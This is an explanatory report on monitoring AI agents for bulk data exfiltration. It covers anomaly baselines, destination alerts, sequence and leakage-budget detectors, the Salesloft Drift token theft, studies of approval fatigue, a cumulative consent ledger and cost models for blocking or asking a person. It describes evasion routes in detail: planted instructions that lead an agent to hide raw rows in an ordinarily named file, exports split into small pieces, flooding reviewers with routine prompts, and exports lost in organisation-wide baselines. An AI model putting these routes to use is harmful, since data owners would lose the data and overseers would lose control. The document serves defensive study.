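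Salesforce's *ApiAnomalyEvent* documents a commercial detector for the company's customer-management software. The detector records an anomaly if, for example, a user who typically downloads 10 accounts downloads 1,000. Each record includes a score from 0 to 1 and a list of the features that contributed to the anomaly. In a sample record, someone retrieved 1,937,568 rows on a Sunday evening. The row count contributed 95% to the anomaly, the network 1.62% and the day of the week 1.42%. The alert arrives after the event because the detector needs time to process the data.

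### Baselines for users, agents and organisations

A z-score depends on whose past activity supplies the average.

| Baseline | Where it works well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Per user | People with steady jobs and their own logins | A manager who asks three questions a year has almost no history, and a shared service account hides who is asking |
| Per agent | An agent that repeats one job, such as filling a dashboard | The history mixes everyone's questions, so one manager's export can look like a busy morning |
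| Per organisation | Thefts through many accounts at once, and new users with no history | A single export disappears in the total |

An export can go unnoticed in the combined daily row count. Suppose all the retailer's agents together return an average of 50 million rows a day, with a standard deviation of 5 million. Copying the million-row customer table would add only 0.2 to that day's z-score.

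Salesforce defines an anomaly as activity sufficiently different from the same account's history. In its example, an employee who planned to take data to a new employer suddenly became more active and looked at records she had never opened. This behavior is good evidence of data theft by a person, but it is weaker evidence for a research agent, which opens unfamiliar records as part of its normal work whenever someone asks an unfamiliar question.

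An agent's baseline can also shift while users keep asking the same questions. A new connector gives it more to search, a new model may plan more queries than the old one, and a version that runs several investigations in parallel can suddenly multiply its activity.

KQL Search's *Agent Grounding Source Enumeration*, also by Alonso, illustrates the difficulty. It counts the different web hosts in an agent's tool calls. It flags an agent that has contacted at least 15 hosts in the past hour if the agent has no history or if that count is at least five times the number it contacted in the previous 14 days. The research agents that Jeong and colleagues studied visited 70–140 domains per request. If the log records every visit as a separate tool call, such an agent would trigger the query with its first question, even a legitimate one. With 70 hosts in its history, it would then have to contact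 350 in an hour to trigger the query again, so almost nothing it did afterwards would be flagged.

Comparing sessions that answer similar questions might give a steadier baseline. If forty managers ask about returns, their sessions should need roughly similar amounts of data. But this method requires sorting the questions by similarity, and the most novel ones would have no comparable sessions.

### The destination

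A company usually knows which storage it owns, so the destination of an export is often easier to judge than its size. Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* describes an alert for agents that export data from Cloud SQL, Google's hosted database service. The detector finds export operations in the audit logs and checks who owns the storage bucket that received the file. If the bucket is outside the organisation, the detector raises a high-severity alert that identifies the agent, database, bucket and file. The alert also gives the scope of the export, which can be the whole database server, one or more databases, some tables or the result of a query.

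Google Cloud also has an alert for exports to a bucket that the organisation owns but has left open to the public. An agent could make this sort of mistake without any attacker involved. One agent, for example, tried to put an internal report on a public code-sharing site.

Neither alert needs a baseline. Both respond to what a request does, regardless of its wording, so the data has already left by the time someone reads them. A legitimate export to a supplier's bucket would also trigger the first alert, unless the retailer had recorded that supplier as an exception.

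The alerts cover only export operations, so they would miss an agent that queried the customer table and put the rows in a web request, an email or a report. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for other routes, including one for remote file-copying tools and several for BigQuery. Saving BigQuery data to a table outside the organisation triggers a high-severity alert, but extracting it to an outside or public bucket triggers a low-severity one. The overview doesn't explain the difference, and a retailer with its data lake in BigQuery would have to remember that some of its most serious alerts carry the lowest rating. All these detectors are still in preview and cover only agents that run on Google's own agent service.

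### The order of actions

Several ordinary steps can be suspicious in combination. MITRE ATT&CK recommends linking a database query, a new file and an outgoing transfer if they occur close together in time. One of Alonso's queries similarly links an agent's answer that contains sensitive data to an external share by the same agent within 30 minutes. In both cases a person chose the suspicious sequence in advance.

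Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, instead derive the normal sequences from an agent's past behaviour. Their system needs only a log of each tool call, with its input, its output and its place in the order. It works as follows:

1. It compares many normal runs to find which tools depend on others and which can run in any order.
2. It splits each run into short units. In a clinic's agent, one unit might look up a symptom, find the right department and fetch that department's checklist.
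3. A language model writes a rule for each type of unit, such as that pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopaedics.
4. For a new run, the system first checks whether each unit has a familiar structure, and then whether the rule's conditions hold. It flags the run if either check fails.

Fetching a checklist before looking up any symptom would fail the check on structure. Sending someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass that check but fail the one on conditions.

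Liu and colleagues tested the system on this clinic agent and on one that handles purchasing requests. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal runs at the clinic and 93.3% in purchasing. On its own, DeepSeek-V3 caught 77.7% and 75.7%. The improvement was greatest for subtle faults. Of 150 purchasing runs that followed a familiar order but had the wrong content, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, caught 13 on its own and 130 with TraceAegis.

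The published precision and accuracy imply a false alarm rate (the share of legitimate runs flagged) of about 3–8% for these two models. For the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT, it was about 36% at the clinic. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where testers deliberately disturbed an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 disturbed sequences, but they give no false alarm rate for that test.

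All three agents follow a largely fixed procedure. The vulnerability agent, for instance, always gathers context, analyses code and writes a report, with some choice of sources. A research agent chooses its next step from what it has just found, so many of its legitimate runs would differ from earlier ones. It might also eventually use its tools in almost every order, and because TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned, its structural check would then flag very little. For the retailer, it seems more practical to list a few dangerous sequences than to learn every normal one.

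### Leaks spread over a conversation

A secret can also leak in pieces too small for any single check to detect. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) proposes NIMBUS, a leakage budget that estimates how much a conversation has revealed. NIMBUS scores the content of the answers, unlike a query budget, which counts questions.

After each answer, a trained model compares it with the real secret and 16 decoys. Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to the real one. The score for that answer, in bits, is:

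Î = log₂(17*p*)

If the answer gives no clue, *p* is 1/17 and the score is zero. If the answer makes the real secret twice as likely as chance, the score is one bit. NIMBUS adds up the scores, removes suspicious parts of an answer when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the answer at 100%. With a budget of 10 bits and one bit per answer, it would remove text from the ninth answer and block the tenth.

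Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns leaked part of a credential. NIMBUS detected 90% of the conversations, after nine turns on average, and blocked nothing by mistake. Llama Guard, a model that judges each turn separately, detected 12%, and a search for the secret's exact text detected none. The conversations that NIMBUS missed had leaked early and ended before the total reached the budget. Starting a new conversation also resets the total unless the company stores it.

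The researchers call these results preliminary, and NIMBUS in its present form would detect bulk exports poorly. No answer can score more than log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so a single answer containing a million customer records would stay within the budget of 10. NIMBUS also examines only the agent's written answers and ignores the values it passes to tools, and an agent would probably send a table through a tool. A running total is still useful for a data lake if the retailer counts distinct rows per user instead of bits and keeps the count across sessions.

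Another part of their system plants fake credentials, called honeytokens, that no legitimate answer should contain. The retailer could scatter 100 fake customer records through its table of a million. A random 5% of the table would include at least one fake record with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Legitimate research will sometimes read the fake records too, so the retailer should look for them in outgoing data rather than in query results.

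### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 thieves used stolen access tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine. They belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft that customers had connected to Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves counted the records of several types before exporting them. They searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems. They also deleted their export jobs, but the logs survived.

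The internet company Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a timeline to the second. The thieves logged in on 12 August and listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system. Over the next two days they examined the structure of its customer support cases, counted its accounts and users, and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 16 August they counted the cases. The next day they logged in from a new IP address at 11:11:23, counted the cases again and started a bulk export at 11:11:56. The export took three minutes and 22 seconds, and they deleted the job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August.

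The table estimates which signals could have revealed this.

| Signal | What the thieves did | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Sent commands straight to Salesforce | No, since nobody wrote a request to an agent |
| Volume | Copied the text of the support cases in one job | Probably, if the chat agent's own account normally read far less |
| Destination | Received the data at addresses outside Drift's systems | Yes, if Cloudflare had a list of the addresses Drift used |
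| Sequence | Counted the cases, exported them and deleted the job within five minutes | Yes, for a rule that linked these steps |

In this kind of theft, Salesforce returns the data to the address that requested it, so that address is the destination. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes an attempt to access the company's Salesforce system with a stolen Drift token, which failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta sells login and access software, but the comparison is unusually clean because the same campaign succeeded where that restriction was missing. Okta adds that many online services don't offer such a restriction.

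*Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two other companies where software did flag suspicious activity. Both were customers of the security company Darktrace, Foulger's employer. The software flagged a login from a rare address, unusual requests to Salesforce and the deletion of a job. At one customer the whole sequence took less than a minute, and the software's suggestion to disable the account was still waiting for a person to confirm it. Two successes chosen by the vendor don't show how often the same software raises false alarms. Databricks' *From TBs to Threat Signals*, which advertises a talk by the security company Astrix, similarly claims that malicious Salesforce access was detected before its public disclosure, and it also gives no figures.

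The thieves began their preparations at Cloudflare four and a half days before the export, which would have been enough time to stop it. But a careful research agent takes the same early steps, checking the catalogue and row counts before it opens any table. Deleting the record of an export is much more suspicious, but it happens after the data has been taken.

The best signal in this case would not help if planted text led the retailer's own agent to export the customer table, because the request to the database would come from the agent's usual address. The retailer would then have to rely on volume, sequence and where the agent sent the data next. Thefts with valid tokens have continued, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports another from late October 2025 through a different Salesforce add-on.

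### One real export among 10,000 sessions

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real exports are rare. Suppose the retailer's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is a harmful export. A detector catches 90% of harmful exports, so its miss rate is 10%, and it has a false alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it produces:

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alerts
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alerts

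Only 0.9 of the 100.9 alerts a day, or about 0.9%, are real. Checking all the alerts at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours a day. At the 3–8% false alarm rates in the TraceAegis tests, there would be 300–800 false alerts a day.

Combining signals can change this greatly. The table assumes that every signal has the same 90% detection and 1% false alarm rate.

| Rule for an alert | Real exports caught per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
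|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.90 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Either of two independent signals | 0.99 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Both of two independent signals | 0.81 | 1 | 45% |
| All of three independent signals | 0.73 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Both of two signals that share 20% of their false alarms | 0.81 | 20 | 4% |

Requiring two signals removes 99% of the false alerts but raises the miss rate from 10% to 19%. If the retailer required three, it would miss more than a quarter of real exports.

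The last row is probably closer to practice, because honest sessions that look odd in one way often look odd in others. For example, the retailer's yearly audit sends an enormous number of rows to the auditor's storage, so it sets off both the volume and destination signals. In the last row, one in five of the first signal's false alarms also triggers the second, and this alone raises false alerts from one a day to 20.

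A single precise signal can work as well as two mediocre ones combined. If only one honest session in 10,000 exported a database to an outside bucket, an alert like Google's would have a false alarm rate of 0.01%. If it also detected 90% of malicious exports, it would give about one false alert for each true one. But it could detect that many only if nearly all malicious exports took that route.

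Real exports may also be much rarer than one a day. If there were one a month, the rule requiring two independent signals would give about 30 false alerts for every 0.81 true ones, so fewer than 3% of its alerts would be real.

Published tests are too small to show whether a detector's false alarm rate is low enough. If there is one export a day, the rate has to be about 0.009% for there to be as many true alerts as false ones. To be reasonably confident that a detector achieves this, a company would need to run it on about 33,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. The accuracy figures for TraceAegis imply that it was tested on about 300 harmless runs for each agent. The retailer could collect 33,000 sessions from its own logs in four days, but someone would have to make sure that none of them was a real export.

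The choice of signals matters as well as their number. Row count and file size measure almost the same thing, so requiring both removes few false alarms. The wording of a request and the destination of the data are less closely related, so a session that is suspicious on both counts deserves prompt attention. But if the retailer required suspicious wording for every alert, it would miss every export that nobody asked an agent for, including thefts like the one at Cloudflare. It would do better to base alerts on what happened to the data, and use the wording to decide which alerts to examine first.

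## What people catch when asked to approve

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. It can therefore stop a bulk export, whereas an alert often arrives after the data has gone. Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends showing users what the agent will send before each call, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". This works only if the person notices that something is wrong.

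### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a controlled test of how often people notice a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

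Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated permission check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), regardless of session length.

The check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. That estimate applies to people who also have to answer dozens of routine prompts. Someone who sees only a few well-chosen prompts may do better.

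There are several reasons for caution:

- Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.
- The testers had no project or data of their own at stake.
- Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who click through prompts fastest may have been more likely to reach 50.
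- The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that refused everything would have scored 100%.
- The prompts showed coding commands, not data exports. An export may be harder to judge, since a spreadsheet with the wrong rows in it looks much like one with the right rows.

Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

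### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because most prompts concern safe commands. If 97 requests in 100 were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The experiment is stronger evidence because the right answer was known.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a plan can be a poor way to do the job, but they suggest that people read plans. A plan describes the user's task in terms the user understands, whereas a permission prompt often shows a line of code. The retailer could ask a manager to approve a research plan that names the data and any outside recipients, and then ask again only before the agent sends something the plan didn't mention.

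Anthropic describes approval fatigue as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many software practitioners recognise it in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

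They paid attention mainly to actions that change things. 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, while 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to protect files, but it does little to stop a research agent from leaking data through searches.

### Requests that involve data

In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that overstepped the task, for example by reading stored passwords.

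Three of the commands ran a script with a familiar name. A log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, which in at least one case sent data to an outside server. Players approved these commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of that kind, so showing the evidence near the prompt evidently wasn't enough. Players also refused many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

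Players in the game caught two-thirds of the threats, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. This is probably largely because about a third of the game's commands were threats and players knew to expect them.

Plain-language prompts help people catch excessive requests, but people still miss many of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of errands and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt named the data, recipient or amount involved. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. About 35% let the agent read private messages it didn't need, and the same share let it read recent bank transactions.

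Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Counting automatic approvals, 19 of the 35 people in this group (54%) let the agent read private messages. Yan cannot say why they approved more, but an "ask" rule may make people feel that they have already been careful. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

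### Why users switch prompts off

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. In 80 of them, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In about 31 reports (the categories can overlap), the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sound decision. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises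 whatever code the script contains.

Overly strict safeguards can also cause approval prompts. Some agents run commands in a sandbox, and when a legitimate command fails there, they ask to run it again outside. After enough of these requests, users turn the sandbox off. One user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

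Public reports give some evidence of how approval prompts fail, but they can't show how often, because people rarely report uneventful sessions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the critical judgement that oversight depends on.

Zhong and colleagues address this with a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and users had fewer decisions to make. The retailer could apply the same reasoning to its research agent, which can redo a query or a draft report but can't take back an email to a supplier.

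### An approved recipient and forbidden rows

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful export if the approval prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

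Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure.

Their solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, starts with a program that records each tool call and its effects. It ignores the agent's own account of what it did. Whenever the agent makes a file *z*′ from sources *z*₁ to *zₖ*, a lineage tracker adds the history of every source to the history of the new file:

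L(*z*′) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*zₖ*)

Here L(*z*) is the set of all material from which *z* is derived. Like FIDES, the tracker treats everything the agent read as a possible source of what it wrote. The ledger also records the operation, such as selecting rows, because sources alone couldn't distinguish permitted totals from forbidden rows when both are derived from the invoices.

Before the agent sends anything, the program compares the expected effect with the user's original restriction. It returns "unknown" if the history is incomplete, "violation" if the effect would break the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

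### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. Each screen in the table adds to the one above it, except the ledger, which contains the same facts as the log.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
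|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The precise tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The user's original instruction and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

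In the invoice case, according to the ledger's statement, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. This is not marked as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction quoted at the top.

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from giving reviewers more information. It is less certain that organising the information in a ledger helped. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers also answered more comprehension questions correctly with the ledger (81.7%, against 76.7%), though this difference could also be due to chance. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved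 7 of 30 with each display.

The ledger improves safety, but reviewers took about twice as long to decide with it as with the conventional prompt, and they found the decisions more demanding. If the retailer's agents produced 42 approval requests a day, total daily review time would rise from about 11 minutes to 23, not counting time lost to interruptions.

These rates would probably not hold in practice, because half of the requests in the test were unsafe. With the conventional prompt, reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test, where each person saw only one unsafe request. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did with the ledger, they would stop the unsafe request about three times in four, but they would also refuse about 142 legitimate ones. More likely, after seeing hundreds of harmless requests, they would approve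 nearly everything, including the unsafe one.

### The ledger as an automatic gate

The volunteers always saw a correct account of the consequences. In real use, the program has to work them out itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately as a gate that blocked every "violation" and "unknown" without asking anyone.

The experiment used two small open models as agents, each with 120 attacked runs and 120 harmless ones. The gate reduced the share of attacked runs with an unauthorised effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 48.3% to 5.8% for Qwen3-8B. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless runs with the gate, a drop of about 3 percentage points.

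In a separate test on 120 violations, the program detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. The program caught 86.2% of the cumulative violations with a memory of earlier steps and 20.0% without it.

The gate is much less useful if some actions go unrecorded. With gaps in the records, detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8%, and agents completed only 76.7% of harmless runs because the gate blocked so many unknowns. A retailer whose staff have copied tables into spreadsheets for years would have many such gaps. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person, with a clear note of what is missing, instead of blocking them.

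### What an export prompt should show

Suppose the agent has attached customers' records to an email from the store manager to the shoe supplier. The approval prompt "Send returns_summary to the supplier?" would give the manager little reason to refuse. The table shows what a better prompt could contain.

| Item | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own instruction, word for word | "Email the supplier the return rates for its shoes" | The manager can compare the action with the request without relying on memory |
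| The data that would leave | 4,312 rows with nine columns, including names and home addresses | The file's name says nothing about its contents |
| The exact recipient | The supplier's address, marked as outside the company | Approval applies to this recipient only |
| Where the data came from | The returns and customer tables, with links to the steps that combined them | The manager can check the claim |
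| The combined effect | The supplier would receive the names and addresses of 4,312 customers | The manager doesn't have to piece the history together |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Nobody can recall the data once the email has gone | An export deserves more care than a draft |
| Anything unknown | The source of one column is missing from the records | A gap in the evidence doesn't look like a clean result |

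The items on instruction, exact action, combined effect and checkable evidence follow Hossain and colleagues' design principles. Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear whether an action can be undone. When OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard asks ChatGPT users for approval, it shows them the information the agent would send. That works for a name or a password, but nobody can read a million rows. For a large export, the request has to show the row count, the column names and a few masked examples instead.

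A program outside the agent should write the description of each action from its own records, because planted text that changes what the agent does can also change how the agent describes it. Changing the file or recipient should cancel the approval, as in *Agent libOS*. The description can still be wrong, and if it sounds confident, people might stop checking. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would catch such an error.

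How the prompt appears also affects what people catch. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd after a single warning at the start, compared with 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every answer and 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work. They conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make the problem easy to verify. Even with the interrupting alert, three-quarters of people noticed nothing odd, and the retailer would weaken the alert further by also using it for routine queries.

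The manager also needs more choices than "allow" and "refuse". Salerno and colleagues advise letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Here, the most useful button might be "send only the monthly totals", because it lets the manager finish the job without sending the customer records. If refusing means abandoning the task, a busy manager has a reason to approve. Few products are likely to offer all of this already. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

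## Choosing between blocking, asking and an automated check

When an agent is about to send customer records outside the company, the system can allow the transfer, block it or ask a person. Asking takes time, and people sometimes approve harmful transfers or refuse legitimate ones. An automated permission check replaces the person with a rule or a model, which also makes both kinds of mistake. The best option depends on how likely the transfer is to be harmful and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

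### What each choice costs

Let:

- *p* be the chance that a request is harmful;
- *L* be the loss if a harmful request goes ahead;
- *D* be the cost of stopping honest work;
- *r* be the cost of one review;
- *m* be the miss rate, the share of harmful requests the reviewer approves;
- *f* be the false alarm rate, the share of honest requests the reviewer refuses.

The expected cost of each choice is then:

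allow = pL

block = (1 − p)D

ask = r + pmL + (1 − p)fD

Suppose a harmful export costs the retailer $1,000,000, stopping an honest one costs $200 and a review costs $10. These amounts are illustrative, and a company would need to use its own. The review rates come from tests described earlier. A habitual reviewer, who answers dozens of routine prompts, has an *m* of 0.864, the rate in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, and an *f* of 0.03, the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject. A careful reviewer has an *m* of 0.242 and an *f* of 0.142, the rates for the consent ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested.

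| Choice | Cost if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | Cost if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | $1,000 | $100 |
| Block | $200 | $200 |
| Ask a habitual reviewer | $880 | $102 |
| Ask a careful reviewer | $280 | $63 |

At 1 in 1,000, careful review costs $10 + $242 + $28 = $280. Blocking is cheaper because $242 of that is harm the reviewer lets through. At 1 in 10,000, careful review is the cheapest choice, while habitual review is slightly worse than no review because it prevents $13.60 of expected loss but costs $16 in time and refused work.

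With these amounts, careful review is the best choice in the table when the chance of harm is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,500. Without a careful reviewer, habitual review is best only between about 1 in 8,500 and 1 in 4,700, where it saves at most $11 a request.

Judging by the model, asking a person about every alert, as many companies would, is often a mistake. If only 0.9% of a detector's alerts are real, a flagged export still has a *p* of 0.009. Blocking it then costs $198, while careful review costs about $2,200. Asking would be worthwhile only if the reviewer missed fewer than 2% of harmful exports. Careful review can be cheaper than blocking when stopping the work is expensive. For example, if the flagged export is the yearly audit file and a refusal would cost $5,000, careful review is cheaper at about $2,900.

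The rates for careful review are probably too favourable, since they come from a test in which half the requests were harmful. The expected cost is also the same for a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000,000 as for a certain loss of $1,000. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for a large retailer, but not for a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $1,000,000.

### Rules that hand the decision back

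Users could settle many of these questions in advance with standing rules, but the people who wrote their own rules in Yan's study chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions in this group, 133 after participants approved them when asked and 15 automatically under "allow" rules.

These participants missed 133 of the 199 excessive actions they saw, which is a miss rate of 0.668 in the model. With the retailer's amounts and a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, asking them would cost at least $678 a request, even if they never refused an honest one. The cost of an "ask" rule depends entirely on how the user answers later, even though the rule feels like a compromise between "allow" and "never".

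The case for a "never" rule was clearest for private information. Every private-data action in the simulated day was excessive, so the rule would have blocked no necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask", but they couldn't have known when they set the rule that every such action would be excessive. In other categories, "never" rules did block necessary work. Across all categories, they blocked 31 excessive actions and 11 necessary ones.

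For another group in the study, a model judged each of the 18 actions beforehand. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. Participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on *L* and *D*. It probably is for exporting a customer table but probably isn't for reading a calendar.

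The study is limited as evidence about companies because nobody's own money or data was at stake, and the people who wrote rules saw prompts only for the categories where they had chosen "ask". Yan suggests showing users examples of the requests an "ask" rule will send them, and turning repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. For the retailer, a rule that customers' names never go to suppliers would settle more cases in advance than a rule to ask about every supplier email.

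### How often to ask

Each prompt also affects the ones that follow it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The simulation used 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, which Turan had labelled by hand. A language model, helped by fixed rules for the clear cases, scored each action for risk, and the system asked the reviewer about every action above a chosen score. The reviewer was perfect up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then got steadily worse. After ℓ reviews:

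reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only 64% of actions let 42% through, even though the system then allowed some dangerous actions without a review. With a capacity of 50, the best policy asked about 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% for asking about everything.

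An attacker could also use up the reviewer's attention with routine requests. If the system asked about 88% of routine actions, a harmful action that came after 50 routine ones had a 40% chance of approval. If it asked about only 26%, that chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 routine actions.

No people took part, and the result follows from the shape Turan chose for the reviewer's decline, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The high absolute figures reflect the difficulty of the actions and are a poor guide to ordinary work.

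A second simulation gives weaker support. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) modelled sessions of ten tasks in which every prompt made the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval and in 35% when it asked about every action. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, they succeeded in 31%, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without a prompt. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the difference between 35% and 31% is weak evidence that asking less often is safer. It seems safer to conclude that a company can drop many prompts with little added risk if it keeps the ones about new recipients and large transfers.

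The simulation's result on split transfers is more useful for bulk exports. A payment split into small pieces got through every time without a limit on the running total, and never with one. Under the cost model, each piece can be too small to justify a review. Suppose someone copies the retailer's customer table in 1,000 pieces, each worth $1,000 to the company. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, allowing one piece has an expected cost of $1, and a review costs $10, so the system allows it. It makes the same choice for all 1,000 pieces, so the expected loss for the whole table is $1,000. *L* therefore has to cover everything the same user or agent has already taken, including in earlier sessions.

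### How Anthropic's check works

An automated check costs very little per request and doesn't tire. The most thoroughly documented one is Claude Code's, which became the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes the process for each action:

1. Reading and searching files goes ahead without a check, because it changes nothing. So do edits inside the project folder.
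2. Other actions, including web requests and calls to outside tools, go to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter's answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.

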